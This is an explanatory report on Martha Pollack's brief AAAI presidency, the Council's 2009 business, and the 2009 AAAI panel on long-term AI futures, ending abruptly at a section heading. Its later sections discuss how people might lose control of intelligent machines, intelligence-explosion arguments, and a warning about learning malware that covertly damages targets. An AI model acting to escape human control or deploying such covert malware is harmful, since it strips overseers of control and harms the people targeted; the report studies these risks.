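# Martha Pollack's AAAI presidency and her statements on AI's role in society

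## Who Martha Pollack is and how her AAAI presidency began and ended

Martha E. Pollack is a computer scientist who researched artificial intelligence for about two decades, then moved into university administration and eventually became president of Cornell. In July 2009 she became president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society of AI researchers. She resigned in March 2010, roughly eight months into a two-year term.

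A short biography can easily leave out that Pollack did not serve a full term. Dartmouth's *Martha Pollack*, a profile for her spring 2025 visit to her old college, mentions the AAAI presidency but gives no dates, so a reader would reasonably assume a full term. Henry Kautz, then chair of computer science at the University of Rochester, served the full term that followed, from 2010 to 2012, and the two presidencies are easy to mix up. Pollack should get neither credit nor blame for anything AAAI did from the spring of 2010 onward, because she had already left the presidency.

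### AAAI and its three presidential offices

AAAI was founded in 1979, and its first A stood for "American" until 2007. Alan Mackworth, the president who oversaw the name change, told colleagues that sister societies understood that AAAI had changed its name because the old one no longer reflected who belonged to it, attended its conferences and wrote for its publications. His remarks are in the minutes printed in AAAI's fall news pages (AAAI, 2007).

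In August 2009, a month after Pollack took office, the University of Rochester (2009) said AAAI had 3,200 members and was the largest professional society for AI researchers in the world. It supported 26 major conferences a year, published journals and books through its own press, and spoke for AI researchers to governments and the public. Its office was small. AAAI's page in the proceedings of a 2009 conference lists an executive director, Carol Hamilton, four other office staff, and a few more people in publishing.

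The Executive Council governs AAAI. Under the bylaws now on AAAI's website, which may differ in places from the 2010 text, the Council consists of the officers, twelve councilors elected by the members for three-year terms, and the chairs of six committees, who generally have no vote. The president is the principal executive officer and presides over the Council's meetings. Council members draw no salary for serving, so an AAAI president has a job elsewhere, as Pollack did.

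The presidency is the middle third of a six-year commitment. According to AAAI's list of past officers, each president since 1985 has spent two years beforehand as president-elect and two years afterwards as past president. Before that, each stage lasted one year. Members vote only for the president-elect, who then moves into the other two offices automatically. When AAAI announced a new president-elect in 2022, it said the three stages exist to ensure continuity and support. The Rochester press release described Kautz's two years before the presidency and two years after it as being "assistant to the president". That slightly understates the job, since under the current bylaws the past president chairs the committee that nominates candidates for office and the one that selects AAAI's fellows.

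So at any time there should be one person learning the job, one doing it and one who has just done it. This is why AAAI could lose a president mid-term without much visible disruption.

### How Pollack came to the office

Pollack's record by 2007 helps explain her election. She earned a degree in linguistics at Dartmouth in 1979 and a doctorate in computer and information science at the University of Pennsylvania in 1986. She spent six years at the AI center of SRI International, a research institute, and nine at the University of Pittsburgh before moving to the University of Michigan in 2000. Her research areas included automated planning (how a program can work out a series of actions to reach a goal) and natural-language processing (getting computers to handle human language). She later applied this kind of work to technology for older people and others with cognitive impairments.

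Pollack stood out from others with good research records because she had also taken on so much of the field's unglamorous work. The University of Michigan's *Professor Pollack named dean of U-M School of Information* (2007) lists most of it. She was program chair of the 15th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 1997, in charge of choosing the papers for one of the field's biggest meetings. From 2001 to 2005 she was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, whose printed volumes AAAI published. She had also won the Computers and Thought Award in 1991 and become an AAAI fellow in 1996.

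She had also served on AAAI's Executive Council as an elected councilor until 1997. She was still helping the organization in May 2007, when she was one of four judges who picked the winners of its special awards at a high-school science fair in Albuquerque. The awards came with $1,000 and a year's free membership.

Pollack apparently ran unopposed. In March 2007 Ron Brachman, the past president who chaired AAAI's Nominating Committee, told the Council that the committee had picked "a president-elect candidate" and eight candidates for four councilor seats. The ballot was due to go out in April. The minutes don't name the president-elect candidate, but it was almost certainly Pollack. The winner in 2007 would become president in 2009, and the officers' page in the 2009 conference proceedings lists her as president-elect under Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research.

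On May 2, 2007, weeks after the ballot was due out, Michigan announced that she would become dean of its School of Information on August 1. She was therefore dean for nearly all of her time as president-elect and all of her time as president.

Pollack was AAAI's nineteenth president and the second woman in the post, after Barbara Grosz in the 1990s. Early presidents included Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who had helped found AI as a field. Pollack is the only president since two-year terms began in 1985 whose term, as listed by AAAI, was shorter than two years.

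### The resignation and who took over

The main source on how Pollack's presidency ended is *AAAI Leadership Transition* (Pollack and Kautz, 2010), a note she signed with her successor in the summer issue of *AI Magazine*, AAAI's quarterly. According to its abstract, Pollack resigned in March and Kautz, then president-elect, took over her duties. He would continue in that role until AAAI's annual business meeting that summer, then start his own two-year term a year early.

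Kautz's move up to president left AAAI without a president-elect, so it called an election for the post. Pollack had also been due to succeed Horvitz, who became past president in 2009, when his term ended in 2011. Her departure left nobody to replace him, so he agreed to stay an extra year, until 2012, to keep the office filled for the whole of Kautz's presidency.

| Period | President | President-elect | Past president |
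|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 to March 2010 | Martha Pollack | Henry Kautz | Eric Horvitz |
| March to July 2010 | Henry Kautz, completing the year | open | Eric Horvitz |
| July 2010 to 2012 | Henry Kautz | Manuela Veloso | Eric Horvitz |
| From 2012 | Manuela Veloso | Thomas Dietterich | Henry Kautz |

The normal rotation had resumed by the last row. An officers' page in a later volume of AAAI proceedings lists Veloso, Dietterich and Kautz in the positions the six-year cycle would give them.

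Every new AAAI president from 1985 to 2009 took office in an odd-numbered year, but from Kautz through Francesca Rossi in 2022, new presidents took office in even-numbered years. If Pollack had served her full term, Kautz would have been president from 2011 to 2013, and his successors would presumably have started a year later as well.

In August 2009, Pollack had just started as AAAI president, and members had elected Kautz president-elect. Some of the confusion over dates comes from a Rochester press release of August 14 that year, which opened with the news that Kautz "has been elected president" of AAAI. Taken literally, that puts the start of his presidency about seven months too early. Assuming that Pollack served the standard two years wrongly extends her presidency to 2011.

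### Why she left

There is no reason for the resignation in the abstract of the note. There is, however, an obvious candidate in the calendar.

On February 24, 2010, Phil Hanlon, the University of Michigan's incoming provost (chief academic officer), announced that Pollack would succeed him as vice provost for academic and budgetary affairs. The university reported the appointment two days later in *U-M School of Information Dean Martha Pollack named vice provost* (2010). It was to take effect on July 1 if the Board of Regents approved. Pollack resigned from AAAI the next month.

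Pollack probably gave up the presidency because of her senior job in the university's central administration. People often drop unpaid outside commitments for such jobs at large universities, and she had more than three years of hers left, about sixteen months as president and then two years as past president.

Still, this explanation is inferred from timing, and it doesn't fit perfectly. She had combined AAAI with a deanship since 2007, so a demanding job alone didn't prevent her from serving. The vice provostship also didn't start until July, the month of AAAI's annual meeting in Atlanta. If that job was the whole reason, she could have finished her first year and handed over at the meeting.

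AAAI's election timetable may explain why Pollack didn't wait to resign. According to AAAI's spring 2010 news pages, members were to receive ballots in April and return them by June 4. Those pages still referred to Pollack as president and described an election for four councilors only, so whoever prepared them was not expecting the presidency to become vacant. A resignation in March left just enough time to add the post of president-elect to the ballot. If she had resigned in July, AAAI would have had no president-elect until it could organize a separate vote. She may have resigned in March to spare AAAI that gap, but no statement from Pollack or AAAI confirms it.

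Pollack's remarks in the Michigan announcement don't settle the matter, since they are all about the university and don't mention AAAI. She said she was excited about the new job and sad to leave the deanship, which she called the best job she had ever had. There is no sign of a quarrel with the association. She and Kautz both put their names to the announcement, which people who leave on bad terms don't usually do, though one joint byline is weak evidence of how either of them felt.

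Pollack rose steadily after taking the Michigan job. In 2013 she succeeded Hanlon for a second time, as provost, when he left to become president of Dartmouth, according to the University of Michigan's *Martha Pollack selected as next U-Michigan provost*. She later became president of Cornell.

### The missing presidential address

A search found no presidential address by Pollack, which would be the natural source for her views as president, and no presidential message from her to the members. AAAI invites each president to give an address during the term, traditionally at its national conference, and *AI Magazine* has printed several.

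AAAI's web page of presidential addresses doesn't include one by Pollack, but the page stops at Bruce Buchanan's address in 2000, so this doesn't show that she never gave one. The page leaves out at least one later address that certainly took place, Mackworth's in 2007, which drew on his work in robot soccer and which Horvitz praised in the winter news pages of AAAI (2007).

The conference calendar is better evidence. AAAI held no conference of its own in 2009, and the next one opened in Atlanta on July 11, 2010, about four months after Pollack resigned, so no AAAI conference fell within her term. All six of the older addresses on the web page, from 1988 to 2000, date from the year after the president took office. By that pattern, Pollack would have given hers in Atlanta. The address is most likely missing because she left before she was due to give it. She may instead have published a message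 in the magazine that the search missed.

The surviving material from the magazine in these months is mostly in other people's words. dblp, a bibliography of computer science, credits the news columns of fall 2009 and summer 2010 to Carol Hamilton, the executive director. Pollack appears in AAAI's news pages, most usefully in the minutes of a Council conference call that she chaired in December 2009, but those are a minute-taker's summary of what she told her colleagues. The search found only one text that she signed in connection with the presidency, the note about giving it up.

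## What AAAI worked on under Pollack

The fullest record of AAAI's business under Pollack is a summary of the Executive Council's two-hour conference call on December 8, 2009, which AAAI printed in its magazine the following spring. Seventeen people joined the call and six missed it, including Kautz, who would succeed Pollack three months later. Pollack opened by saying that the meeting would be short and would stick to a few key issues, and she asked twice for feedback on the format.

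Pollack presented two of the five agenda items, an offer of money from a research journal and the idea of a federated AI conference. The other three were colleagues' reports on the budget, the AI Topics website and relations with the government, and the minutes don't give her opinion on these. She presumably had a say in the agenda, so it is some guide to her priorities, but the views in the reports are her colleagues'.

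The minutes contain nothing about the 2008–2009 panel on AI's long-term future, although Horvitz, who had convened it, was on the call and its interim report was only four months old. The Council had also met in the summer of 2009 and may have discussed the panel then. The minutes of that meeting probably appeared in the winter news pages, which dblp's *AI Magazine, Volume 30* lists, but a search did not find the text.

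For the years under Kautz, the search found only the minutes of a call on April 27, 2012, which AAAI printed that fall. If an initiative doesn't appear in the minutes after December 2009, the Council may have dealt with it at a meeting whose minutes the search didn't find. On the 2012 call, Carol Hamilton, the executive director, told the Council that the coming ballot would have two presidential candidates for the first time, so Pollack must have run unopposed in 2007.

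### Money and members

Ted Senator, the secretary-treasurer, gave a fairly positive budget report. AAAI's investments had risen 35 percent from their low point in April 2009. A gain of that size would offset an earlier fall of about 26 percent, but the minutes don't include the size of the actual fall, so it's unclear whether the investments had fully recovered.

AAAI planned to run a deficit and cover it from its investments, with the goal of drawing them down by 3–5 percent. After substantial cuts in 2008, Senator expected the 2010 budget to meet that goal, and the 2009 deficit looked likely to be about $45,000 smaller than planned. He attributed the 2010 forecast partly to expanded conference services and partly to the healthier portfolio. The market recovery had enlarged the portfolio, so the same deficit was a smaller percentage of it.

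The Council continued to worry about membership, which fell in 2009. It agreed that the bad economy was a key reason. Another was that AAAI had held no conference that year, and many members routinely renew there. That problem would presumably ease once AAAI met in Atlanta in July 2010. The minutes give no membership figures, so it's hard to tell how serious the fall was.

The Council's ideas for attracting and keeping members were mostly cheap:

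- sending a poster of the "AI Landscape" to computer science departments
- building up AAAI's presence on Facebook and LinkedIn
- putting more people from outside the United States on the Council and its committees
- offering prizes to new members, or rewards to members who recruited others

By the spring issue AAAI was advertising its Facebook and LinkedIn pages to readers.

Most of the Council thought new grades of membership, including a senior one, might do more than anything else to keep members. The chairs of the membership committee were already looking into the idea, and the minutes don't connect it with Pollack personally.

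AAAI carried out this plan under Kautz, announcing its first nine Senior Members, including Senator, in August 2011. Candidates needed at least ten years of professional activity and five consecutive years of AAAI membership. The membership rule fits the plan's original purpose well, since it gives researchers who want the title a reason not to let their membership lapse.

Senior membership still exists, with the same two requirements and a limit of 25 new members a year. AAAI's website lists 25 new senior members in 2014, one in 2016 and eleven in 2026. AAAI has given the status to roughly 140 people in sixteen years, too few to have directly solved a membership problem even in a society that had 3,200 members in 2009. The hope of getting the title may have kept other people paying their dues, but this report has no figures to test that.

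### Reviving AI Topics

AI Topics, AAAI's public information website, takes up more of the minutes than any other subject. AAAI started the site in 2000 for high-school and undergraduate students, teachers, journalists and the general public. Editors chose what it linked to, and AAAI's office relied on it when answering daily questions about AI. By December 2009, its page of AI news had been dormant for months, and Sheila McIlraith was chairing a temporary committee on what to do with the site.

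McIlraith presented the committee's proposal with Bruce Buchanan, a former AAAI president who had long worked on the site. They told the Council that the committee thought AAAI had a responsibility to tell the public what it and AI scientists were doing, and that it should be thoughtful about how it presented AI.

This is the closest thing to a position on AI and society in the December minutes. It was the committee's position, and the minutes record no comment on it from Pollack. It is also pretty vague, with no example of a careless way to present AI and no mention of dangers or exaggerated claims.

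The idea was not new. Buchanan and Glick (2002) had already argued in *AI Topics* for what their subtitle called "a responsibility to celebrate AI responsibly". Their examples of questions from the public included a request for real business applications of AI and a question about whether a machine with a mind and feelings would have rights.

Pollack had earlier been one of nine people in the working group behind AAAI's 2008 strategic plan, according to the references in *A Virtual Archive for the History of AI* (Buchanan, Eckroth and Smith, 2013). A clause in the plan committed AAAI to preserving the history of the field, and Buchanan, Eckroth and Smith cite it as a reason for the archive they built on AI Topics. There's no way to tell which parts of the plan were Pollack's work.

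McIlraith's committee wanted an editor-in-chief and a group of volunteer associate editors, each responsible for a research area. A summer intern could handle occasional redesigns. McIlraith warned that the site would have to support itself financially and that it needed dedicated volunteers who would continue the work.

Several Council members wondered whether AAAI should put this effort into Wikipedia, which more people used and cited. Others worried about Wikipedia's lack of oversight and pointed out that it couldn't accommodate several things AI Topics did. Someone suggested that the associate editors could recruit students and others to monitor Wikipedia's AI articles as well.

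The Council recommended work on both AI Topics and Wikipedia. It wanted to keep what was unique about AI Topics and look into an editorial board and how to fund one. It also wanted a plan for a strong presence on Wikipedia, and studies of how to divide material between the two sites and how to reach the widest audience. That was a lot of work for an association with a tiny office and a website already short of volunteers.

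After the *AI Journal*, one of the field's main research journals, announced possible funding, Pollack asked the Council how AAAI might use it. Suggestions included bringing speakers from countries with emerging AI communities to AAAI's conference, distributing the AI poster abroad, and developing robotics materials for schools. Tony Cohn, the journal's coeditor, said the funding was meant to have a broad impact. The Council agreed that AI Topics was the best fit.

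A narrower proposal went around by email on December 21. AAAI would host a revived AI Topics, Buchanan could form an editorial board to choose the content, and AAAI would contribute $10,000 once. After that the site would have to support itself, through advertising or gifts if necessary. The proposal included nothing about Wikipedia. The Council approved it on January 5, 2010, with 10 in favor, 1 against, 1 abstaining and 4 absent. The minutes don't list individual votes, so Pollack's is unknown.

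The site was revived, and the news service was running again by August 2010, five months after Pollack resigned. Software now did most of the work. Eckroth, Dong and colleagues (2012) explain in *NewsFinder* that they automated the job because finding and posting stories by hand took so much time.

Each Sunday their program searched 37 preferred news sources and Google News, and found about 170 stories. It kept only stories that contained at least two different terms from a list of 107, which included "machine translation" and "ethical issues". Nineteen trained classifiers, one for each of the site's subject categories, then checked which categories each story belonged to. The program discarded stories that fit none of them, removed duplicates and picked up to twelve for the week. A person had to approve the selection before it went out.

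By 2013 the site also had an archive of nearly 1,850 influential AI publications, most with links to a copy or a listing elsewhere online. Buchanan and colleagues thanked the AI Journal Foundation and the National Science Foundation for grants, so AI Topics did receive money connected with the journal, as the Council had wanted. It is more doubtful that the site ever met the condition of supporting itself, since Buchanan and Smith (2013) still acknowledged AAAI among the funders that July in *Meeting the Responsibility to Explain AI*.

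Their figures also give some support to the people who had argued for Wikipedia. AI Topics had 26,663 visitors in the first half of 2013, and about 226 visits a day. That's respectable for a specialist site, but small for AAAI's main effort to explain AI to the public. Neither of the 2013 accounts mentions a Wikipedia project. AAAI still links to AI Topics, now called "AITopics", from its website's main menu.

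Pollack deserves a modest share of the credit. She chaired the meeting that discussed the rescue, raised the question of the journal's finances, and was president when the Council approved the $10,000. Buchanan and his collaborators did the work, nearly all of it after she left office.

### A contact in Washington

Ron Brachman had recently agreed to chair a temporary committee on whether AAAI should have a government liaison, either a person or a committee. He saw two jobs for it.

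One of the liaison's two jobs was to be the contact for officials in Washington who needed informed advice about AI, whether for a funding program, a policy discussion or an important appointment. The liaison would also approach agencies to offer AAAI's help. The other job was to collect news of funding opportunities and important government committees in one place for AI researchers.

Brachman's plan was thus partly about giving advice and partly about getting grants. The plan included nothing about regulating AI or about AI's risks, although "policy discussions" could have covered either.

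His report was mostly a list of what he still needed from the Council. He wanted to know which agencies and people mattered most, who in AI already knew them, and which other computer scientists did this sort of job well. He also asked how the liaison should relate to the Computing Research Association (CRA) and its Computing Community Consortium, which already had ties with AAAI, because he didn't want to duplicate their work. The minutes record no vote or decision on the liaison.

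No later sign of the liaison was found. In the April 2012 minutes, Carla Brodley reports to the Council as AAAI's liaison to the CRA, a different role. She describes a program, centered on a one-day workshop in Washington, that the consortium had set up the year before to teach a small group of computing researchers how science policy gets made. She also covers the outlook for National Science Foundation funding. AAAI was therefore getting some of what Brachman had in mind through an organization for computing as a whole. That may be why it apparently never set up its own office.

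### The federated conference

In the minutes, the project most closely tied to Pollack is the federated conference, a proposal to bring conferences from several areas of AI together in one large event. The Council was enthusiastic about exploring the idea at its summer meeting, and by December Pollack had done some of the preliminary work.

She and Hamilton had talked to representatives of the Federated Computing Research Conference, an event of this kind run by the ACM, a society for computer scientists. Pollack reported that AAAI wouldn't fit into it well, because the event brought together smaller conferences and allowed few parallel sessions. AAAI had a lot to fit in. Its plans for Atlanta in 2010 included a main technical track, five special tracks, 15 tutorials, 13 workshops, robot exhibits and a computer poker competition.

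That left the option of building something new around AI. Pollack had asked representatives of other AI conferences whether their communities would find it attractive, and reported that people were generally interested. This was encouraging, but nobody had committed to giving up control of their conference's dates and location, which is a much bigger step than expressing interest.

The Council then discussed a less ambitious possibility, a nontechnical conference of invited talks, tutorials and panels about the big picture in AI. It wouldn't compete with the specialist meetings, and the Council thought it could inspire students. Paying for people's travel was a problem, so members suggested adding evening poster sessions or applying for government grants. Another suggestion was to assign a commentator to each paper, as AAAI's early conferences had done.

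The Council left the smaller Executive Committee to decide in the coming months whether to go ahead. Pollack resigned in March, and the search found no record of a decision. The plan may have lapsed because the person making the calls had left, or because the other conferences were less keen once it came to details.

In the fall of 2012, AAAI announced that it would hold its 2014 conference alongside the Cognitive Science Society's in Québec City. This was much easier than merging the calendars of several AI conferences, and nothing in the announcement links it to Pollack's earlier conversations.

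## The panel on AI's long-term future and what became of it

Pollack inherited an unfinished study from her predecessor, Eric Horvitz. In 2008 Horvitz had set up the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures to consider how AI might change society, including whether people could lose control of the technology. The panel's two chairs issued an interim report in August 2009, about a month after Pollack took office, but the final report apparently never came out.

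### Who was on the panel and how it worked

The panel's remit is still on AAAI's website. Horvitz wanted the panelists to consider what AI might achieve and when, including the possibility that computers would match or surpass human intelligence. They were to respond to fears about losing control of intelligent machines and look at the economic, legal and ethical problems such machines might cause. They would also discuss whether AI researchers needed guidelines and whether policies should constrain how autonomous systems behave.

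The remit mentions two writers who had helped spread these fears. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that machines able to design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, later popularized the "singularity", the moment when people would create smarter-than-human machines and change would become so fast that the human era would end. Horvitz said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that he had expected to have to make some sort of statement eventually, because people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal.

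The 25 panelists, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell, were mostly prominent researchers, such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. Barbara Grosz, David Waltz, Alan Mackworth and Mitchell were former AAAI presidents, and Selman, Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich later became president. Pollack, then president-elect, is not on the published list. The search found no explanation, and the reason may be mundane, since she was running a school at Michigan at the time. Her absence doesn't suggest that she disapproved of the study, but the panel's conclusions can't be attributed to her.

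The panelists discussed the issues by email and phone for several months. David McAllester chaired a group on the pace of AI and concerns about control, Milind Tambe chaired one on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and Waltz chaired one on ethics and law.

The panelists then met at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. AAAI dates the meeting to the weekend of February 21–22, 2009, and names 19 panelists in the group photo. The New York Times dated it to Wednesday, February 25, which is probably a mistake.

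The choice of Asilomar for the panel's meeting recalled a 1975 meeting there, where molecular biologists discussed recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The biologists had halted some of their experiments because of the possible dangers, and the meeting led to guidelines that let the work continue. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that they had picked Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place to meet, and partly because it stood for scientists taking responsibility for their work. They didn't want to take the comparison further, because the biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI was advancing gradually, at a pace that AI researchers themselves called somewhat disappointing.

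Horvitz and Selman brought the study to a wider audience on July 15, 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Pasadena. IJCAI's program, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists a one-hour session in which the two chairs moderated and six other panelists presented highlights. It does not list Pollack as a speaker.

### What the interim report found

The interim report is optimistic overall. The panelists expected AI to do a lot of good in areas such as healthcare, education and transportation, and most of their advice was about what they called "rough edges".

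The subgroup on control thought that the public, futurists and science-fiction writers focused on utopias and catastrophes and overlooked the ordinary problems of using AI. The panelists reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and were generally skeptical that one would happen. They also doubted that a singularity was coming or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale.

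They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the range of behaviors of complex systems, to minimize unexpected outcomes. Verifying a system here means establishing what it might do in every situation it could encounter, which is much harder than testing it on a few examples.

Some panelists also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish the forms it could take, so that they could work out how likely and dangerous each one was. If some panelists thought the idea was still too vague to assess properly, it's hard to see why the panel was confident in calling it unlikely.

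The subgroup nonetheless suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were comfortable. It also wanted to teach the public about AI's promise and turn attention to nearer-term problems. But when Horvitz and Selman reported that the panelists were skeptical, they gave almost none of the panelists' reasons beyond the remark that progress had been gradual. One panelist, Sheila McIlraith, brought the plan to revive AI Topics to Pollack's Council that December, but the minutes don't link it to this advice.

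On shorter-term problems, the panelists saw a good case for using AI to protect people's privacy and for more work on how people and machines share a task. They wanted smooth handovers between automated reasoning and human control, and machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainty.

Horvitz and Selman's most specific warning was that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that could learn and reason, study a person or organization over a long period, and then secretly do serious damage. They knew of no such attempts, but wanted researchers in security, cryptography and AI to start working on defenses before any evidence of them appeared.

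The subgroup on ethics and law discussed systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or a military target. It wasn't clear who would be liable if such a system did something damaging that nobody had foreseen. The subgroup also considered machines that appear to care about people but have no feelings, and recommended bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

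Horvitz had built a similar machine himself. According to The New York Times, he had recently demonstrated a voice-based system that asked patients about their symptoms. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhea, the face on the screen said it was sorry to hear that. A physician told Horvitz that expressing sympathy this way was a great idea, because he had no time to do it himself.

The panel's remit also included the timing of AI's successes, a topic originally assigned to Tambe's group. The interim report doesn't forecast when AI might reach human-level abilities, and it has the subgroup on shorter-term challenges instead of one on disruptive advances. Without a forecast, the panel's skepticism is hard to check, because "unlikely" could have meant unlikely within twenty years or unlikely ever.

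### The press and the critics

Newspaper readers had seen a more alarming account before the interim report appeared. The New York Times story of July 25 began with scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by advances in AI and were debating limits on research. It reported only further down that they generally discounted highly centralized superintelligences. Gizmodo's *Specter of Deadly A.I. Looms In Wake of Invite-Only Asilomar Conference* called the newspaper's headline ominous, though its own was too. It added that a growing number of scientists thought people should be afraid of dangerous AI, which was close to the opposite of what the panel concluded.

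Still, the newspaper account included things that the interim report left out. According to The New York Times, the scientists agreed that concern about technology destroying a widening range of jobs was legitimate. Horvitz and Selman didn't mention jobs, although the panel's remit included socioeconomic issues. The scientists also agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would, but the interim report mentions weapons only as an example of a high-stakes decision. It also omits Horvitz's suggestion that researchers might do some work in a high-security laboratory.

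Mitchell told the newspaper that the meeting had changed his thinking. He had gone in very optimistic, believing that both Ray Kurzweil, who predicted a technological utopia, and Bill Joy, who feared disaster, were far off in their predictions. He came out wanting to speak up more about these issues, especially the vast amounts of data companies and others were collecting on people's lives. The story doesn't mention Pollack and still describes Horvitz as AAAI's president.

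The best-informed criticism came in 2012, in short commentaries by Vinge and Itamar Arel. They accompanied *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), a reprint of the chairs' text in the essay collection *Singularity Hypotheses*.

Vinge's commentary was mild, though the panel had rejected the idea he was famous for. He agreed with the panelists that AI research was only part of a much larger human effort, with demand for better computing coming from almost every direction. He also agreed that collaboration tools were important, and considered them, along with continued discussion, the most important way to ensure a good outcome. He thought the singularity was unlike climate change because avoiding disaster was only part of it and most people would take part for happy reasons. He didn't address the panel's claim that radical outcomes were unlikely.

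Arel was much more critical of the interim report. He thought it reflected disappointment among researchers, who had waited so long for a breakthrough that they had settled for a narrow view of AI. He argued that a breakthrough could still come in the fairly near future, so people should already be asking how long they would be able to control the resulting machines and how to keep them from adversaries. He warned that dismissing these scenarios could be "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

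Arel named deep learning, then a niche, as a promising approach, and it now underlies the leading AI models. But he expected the big advances to come from neuroscience. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that experts attributed the main recent advances in generative AI to using ever more computing power and data.

A contributor to a web forum on the risks of AI had made a simpler complaint in 2010. The contributor, who had only just heard of the panel, quoted its skeptical conclusions and had yet to find anything it had published to justify them. The complaint was fair, especially when applied to the advice about public outreach, because AAAI could not reassure people by sharing the scientists' reasoning until someone had written it down. The search found no reply from Horvitz or Selman to this complaint or to Arel's.

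### The final report

The missing arguments would most naturally have appeared in a full report. The New York Times wrote in July 2009 that a report was expected later that year, though this may have been the interim one. The chairs wrote in August that the final report had "not yet been issued", which suggests that they still planned one.

The 2012 reprint contains the same words, but the publisher may simply have reproduced the 2009 text. AAAI's page on the panel is stronger evidence, since it links to the interim report, the slides from Pasadena and the newspaper story, but to no later report. Horvitz didn't mention a final report either when he looked back on the panel's work in 2014, so the chairs very likely never issued one.

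There is no evidence that Pollack was involved in this. Horvitz and Selman led the study, and Horvitz was still on the Council after Pollack resigned. She was president during the months when a follow-up would have been most timely, but the search found no record of her requesting or stopping one.

### The One Hundred Year Study

*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) explains that many of the issues the AAAI panel had discussed were too hard to settle in one go. Horvitz wanted a program that would keep returning to them for a century, and thought a university would be the most stable home. In early 2014 he proposed moving the project to Stanford, which accepted that June.

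The study, known as AI100, has a standing committee with rotating membership. Every five years the committee recruits a panel of experts, who spend about a year assessing AI and its effects and then publish a report. This arrangement fixed a weakness of the AAAI panel, which depended on one president's initiative and had no schedule after he left office.

Horvitz's list of possible topics kept many from 2009, including liability, criminal AI and methods for keeping autonomous systems safe. He was noticeably more open on the question of control, asking whether catastrophic outcomes were possible, how they might come about and what research would help, instead of concluding that they were unlikely. But he thought the harm from adopting useful AI too slowly would probably continue to outweigh the concerns that some people had raised, and he hoped studies might calm fears by showing that some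 outcomes were infeasible.

Ten years later Horvitz went further. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) called for priority to be given to scrutinizing potential catastrophes, including "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems", and for laws to keep developers from deploying powerful systems that fell short of standards of due diligence. Three of its four authors, Horvitz, McIlraith and Peter Stone, had been on the 2009 panel. The paper didn't say that a catastrophe was likely, so it didn't strictly contradict the earlier judgment. But their advice had changed a great deal, from reassuring the public to preparing for catastrophes.

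AI100 published its third report on November 10, 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). McIlraith now chairs the standing committee, according to the AI100 website. One of the panel's twelve main conclusions was that risks once seen as pure science fiction were now emerging. In 2009, the control subgroup had counted science-fiction writers among those distracting the public from more practical problems.

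Experts still have no consensus, and the general agreement that Horvitz and Selman described is gone. ASIS, a security association, reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found widely differing opinions on how likely a loss of control was, with some experts calling it implausible.

### AAAI's 2025 panel

AAAI returned to the subject under Francesca Rossi, its president from 2022 to 2025. She recruited 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and covered 17 topics. Seven of them had been on the 2009 panel, including both of its chairs. Kautz also took part, but Pollack isn't listed. Unlike the 2009 panel, this one finished a full report, AAAI (2025), which includes the results of a survey of 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics.

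Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell, who led the chapter on ethics and safety, said that AI had gone through several "winters", when the field lost confidence and support after researchers promised too much. Researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future and left that to philosophers and other outsiders. If Conitzer and Russell are right, the 2009 panel's skepticism was partly a professional habit, which makes it weaker evidence about what AI would do. The panel also had some technical grounds for doubt, since progress at the time was slow.

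The survey also covered artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across all intellectual tasks. The Decoder reported in *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Seventy percent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82 percent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* noted that 77 percent prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits, while 23 percent preferred pursuing AGI directly.

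The AGI percentages may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer and only 31 percent took the questions on robots and other embodied AI. The 76 percent doubted one route to AGI, which is different from doubting that AGI is possible. Respondents answered by early 2025, before a period of very fast progress. Rossi, Horvitz, Russell and Holger Hoos were still debating the subject that December, in a video discussion announced in AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025).

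### The 2009 judgments beside the AI of 2026

The panel's skepticism about an intelligence explosion looks less justified than it did. Its chairs had described progress in AI as gradual, but the AI100 panel called the pace of the past five years unprecedented, as Smith reported. AI was also transforming software development, which matters for Good's argument because AI systems are themselves software. That isn't yet an explosion, which would require each improvement to speed up the next with less and less human help. The 2009 panel's warning about crime was a good one, since the AI100 panel named cybersecurity as a major area of risk and AI systems had by then found serious security flaws in code, according to Constantin. Conitzer and Russell wrote in 2025 that current methods for getting AI to do what people really want tended to be extremely brittle. This is far from the large-scale loss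 of control that the 2009 panel doubted, but it is a good reason to do the research the panel wanted on verifying what complex systems will do.

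## What Pollack has said about AI's benefits and dangers

Pollack's most detailed statements about AI and society come from 2004 and 2005, several years before her AAAI presidency, and are about helping older people remember to eat and take their medicine. The search found almost nothing from the two decades that followed. Her next substantial remarks are from 2025, after she had retired as president of Cornell, and are mostly about universities.

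### Her case for AI in elder care

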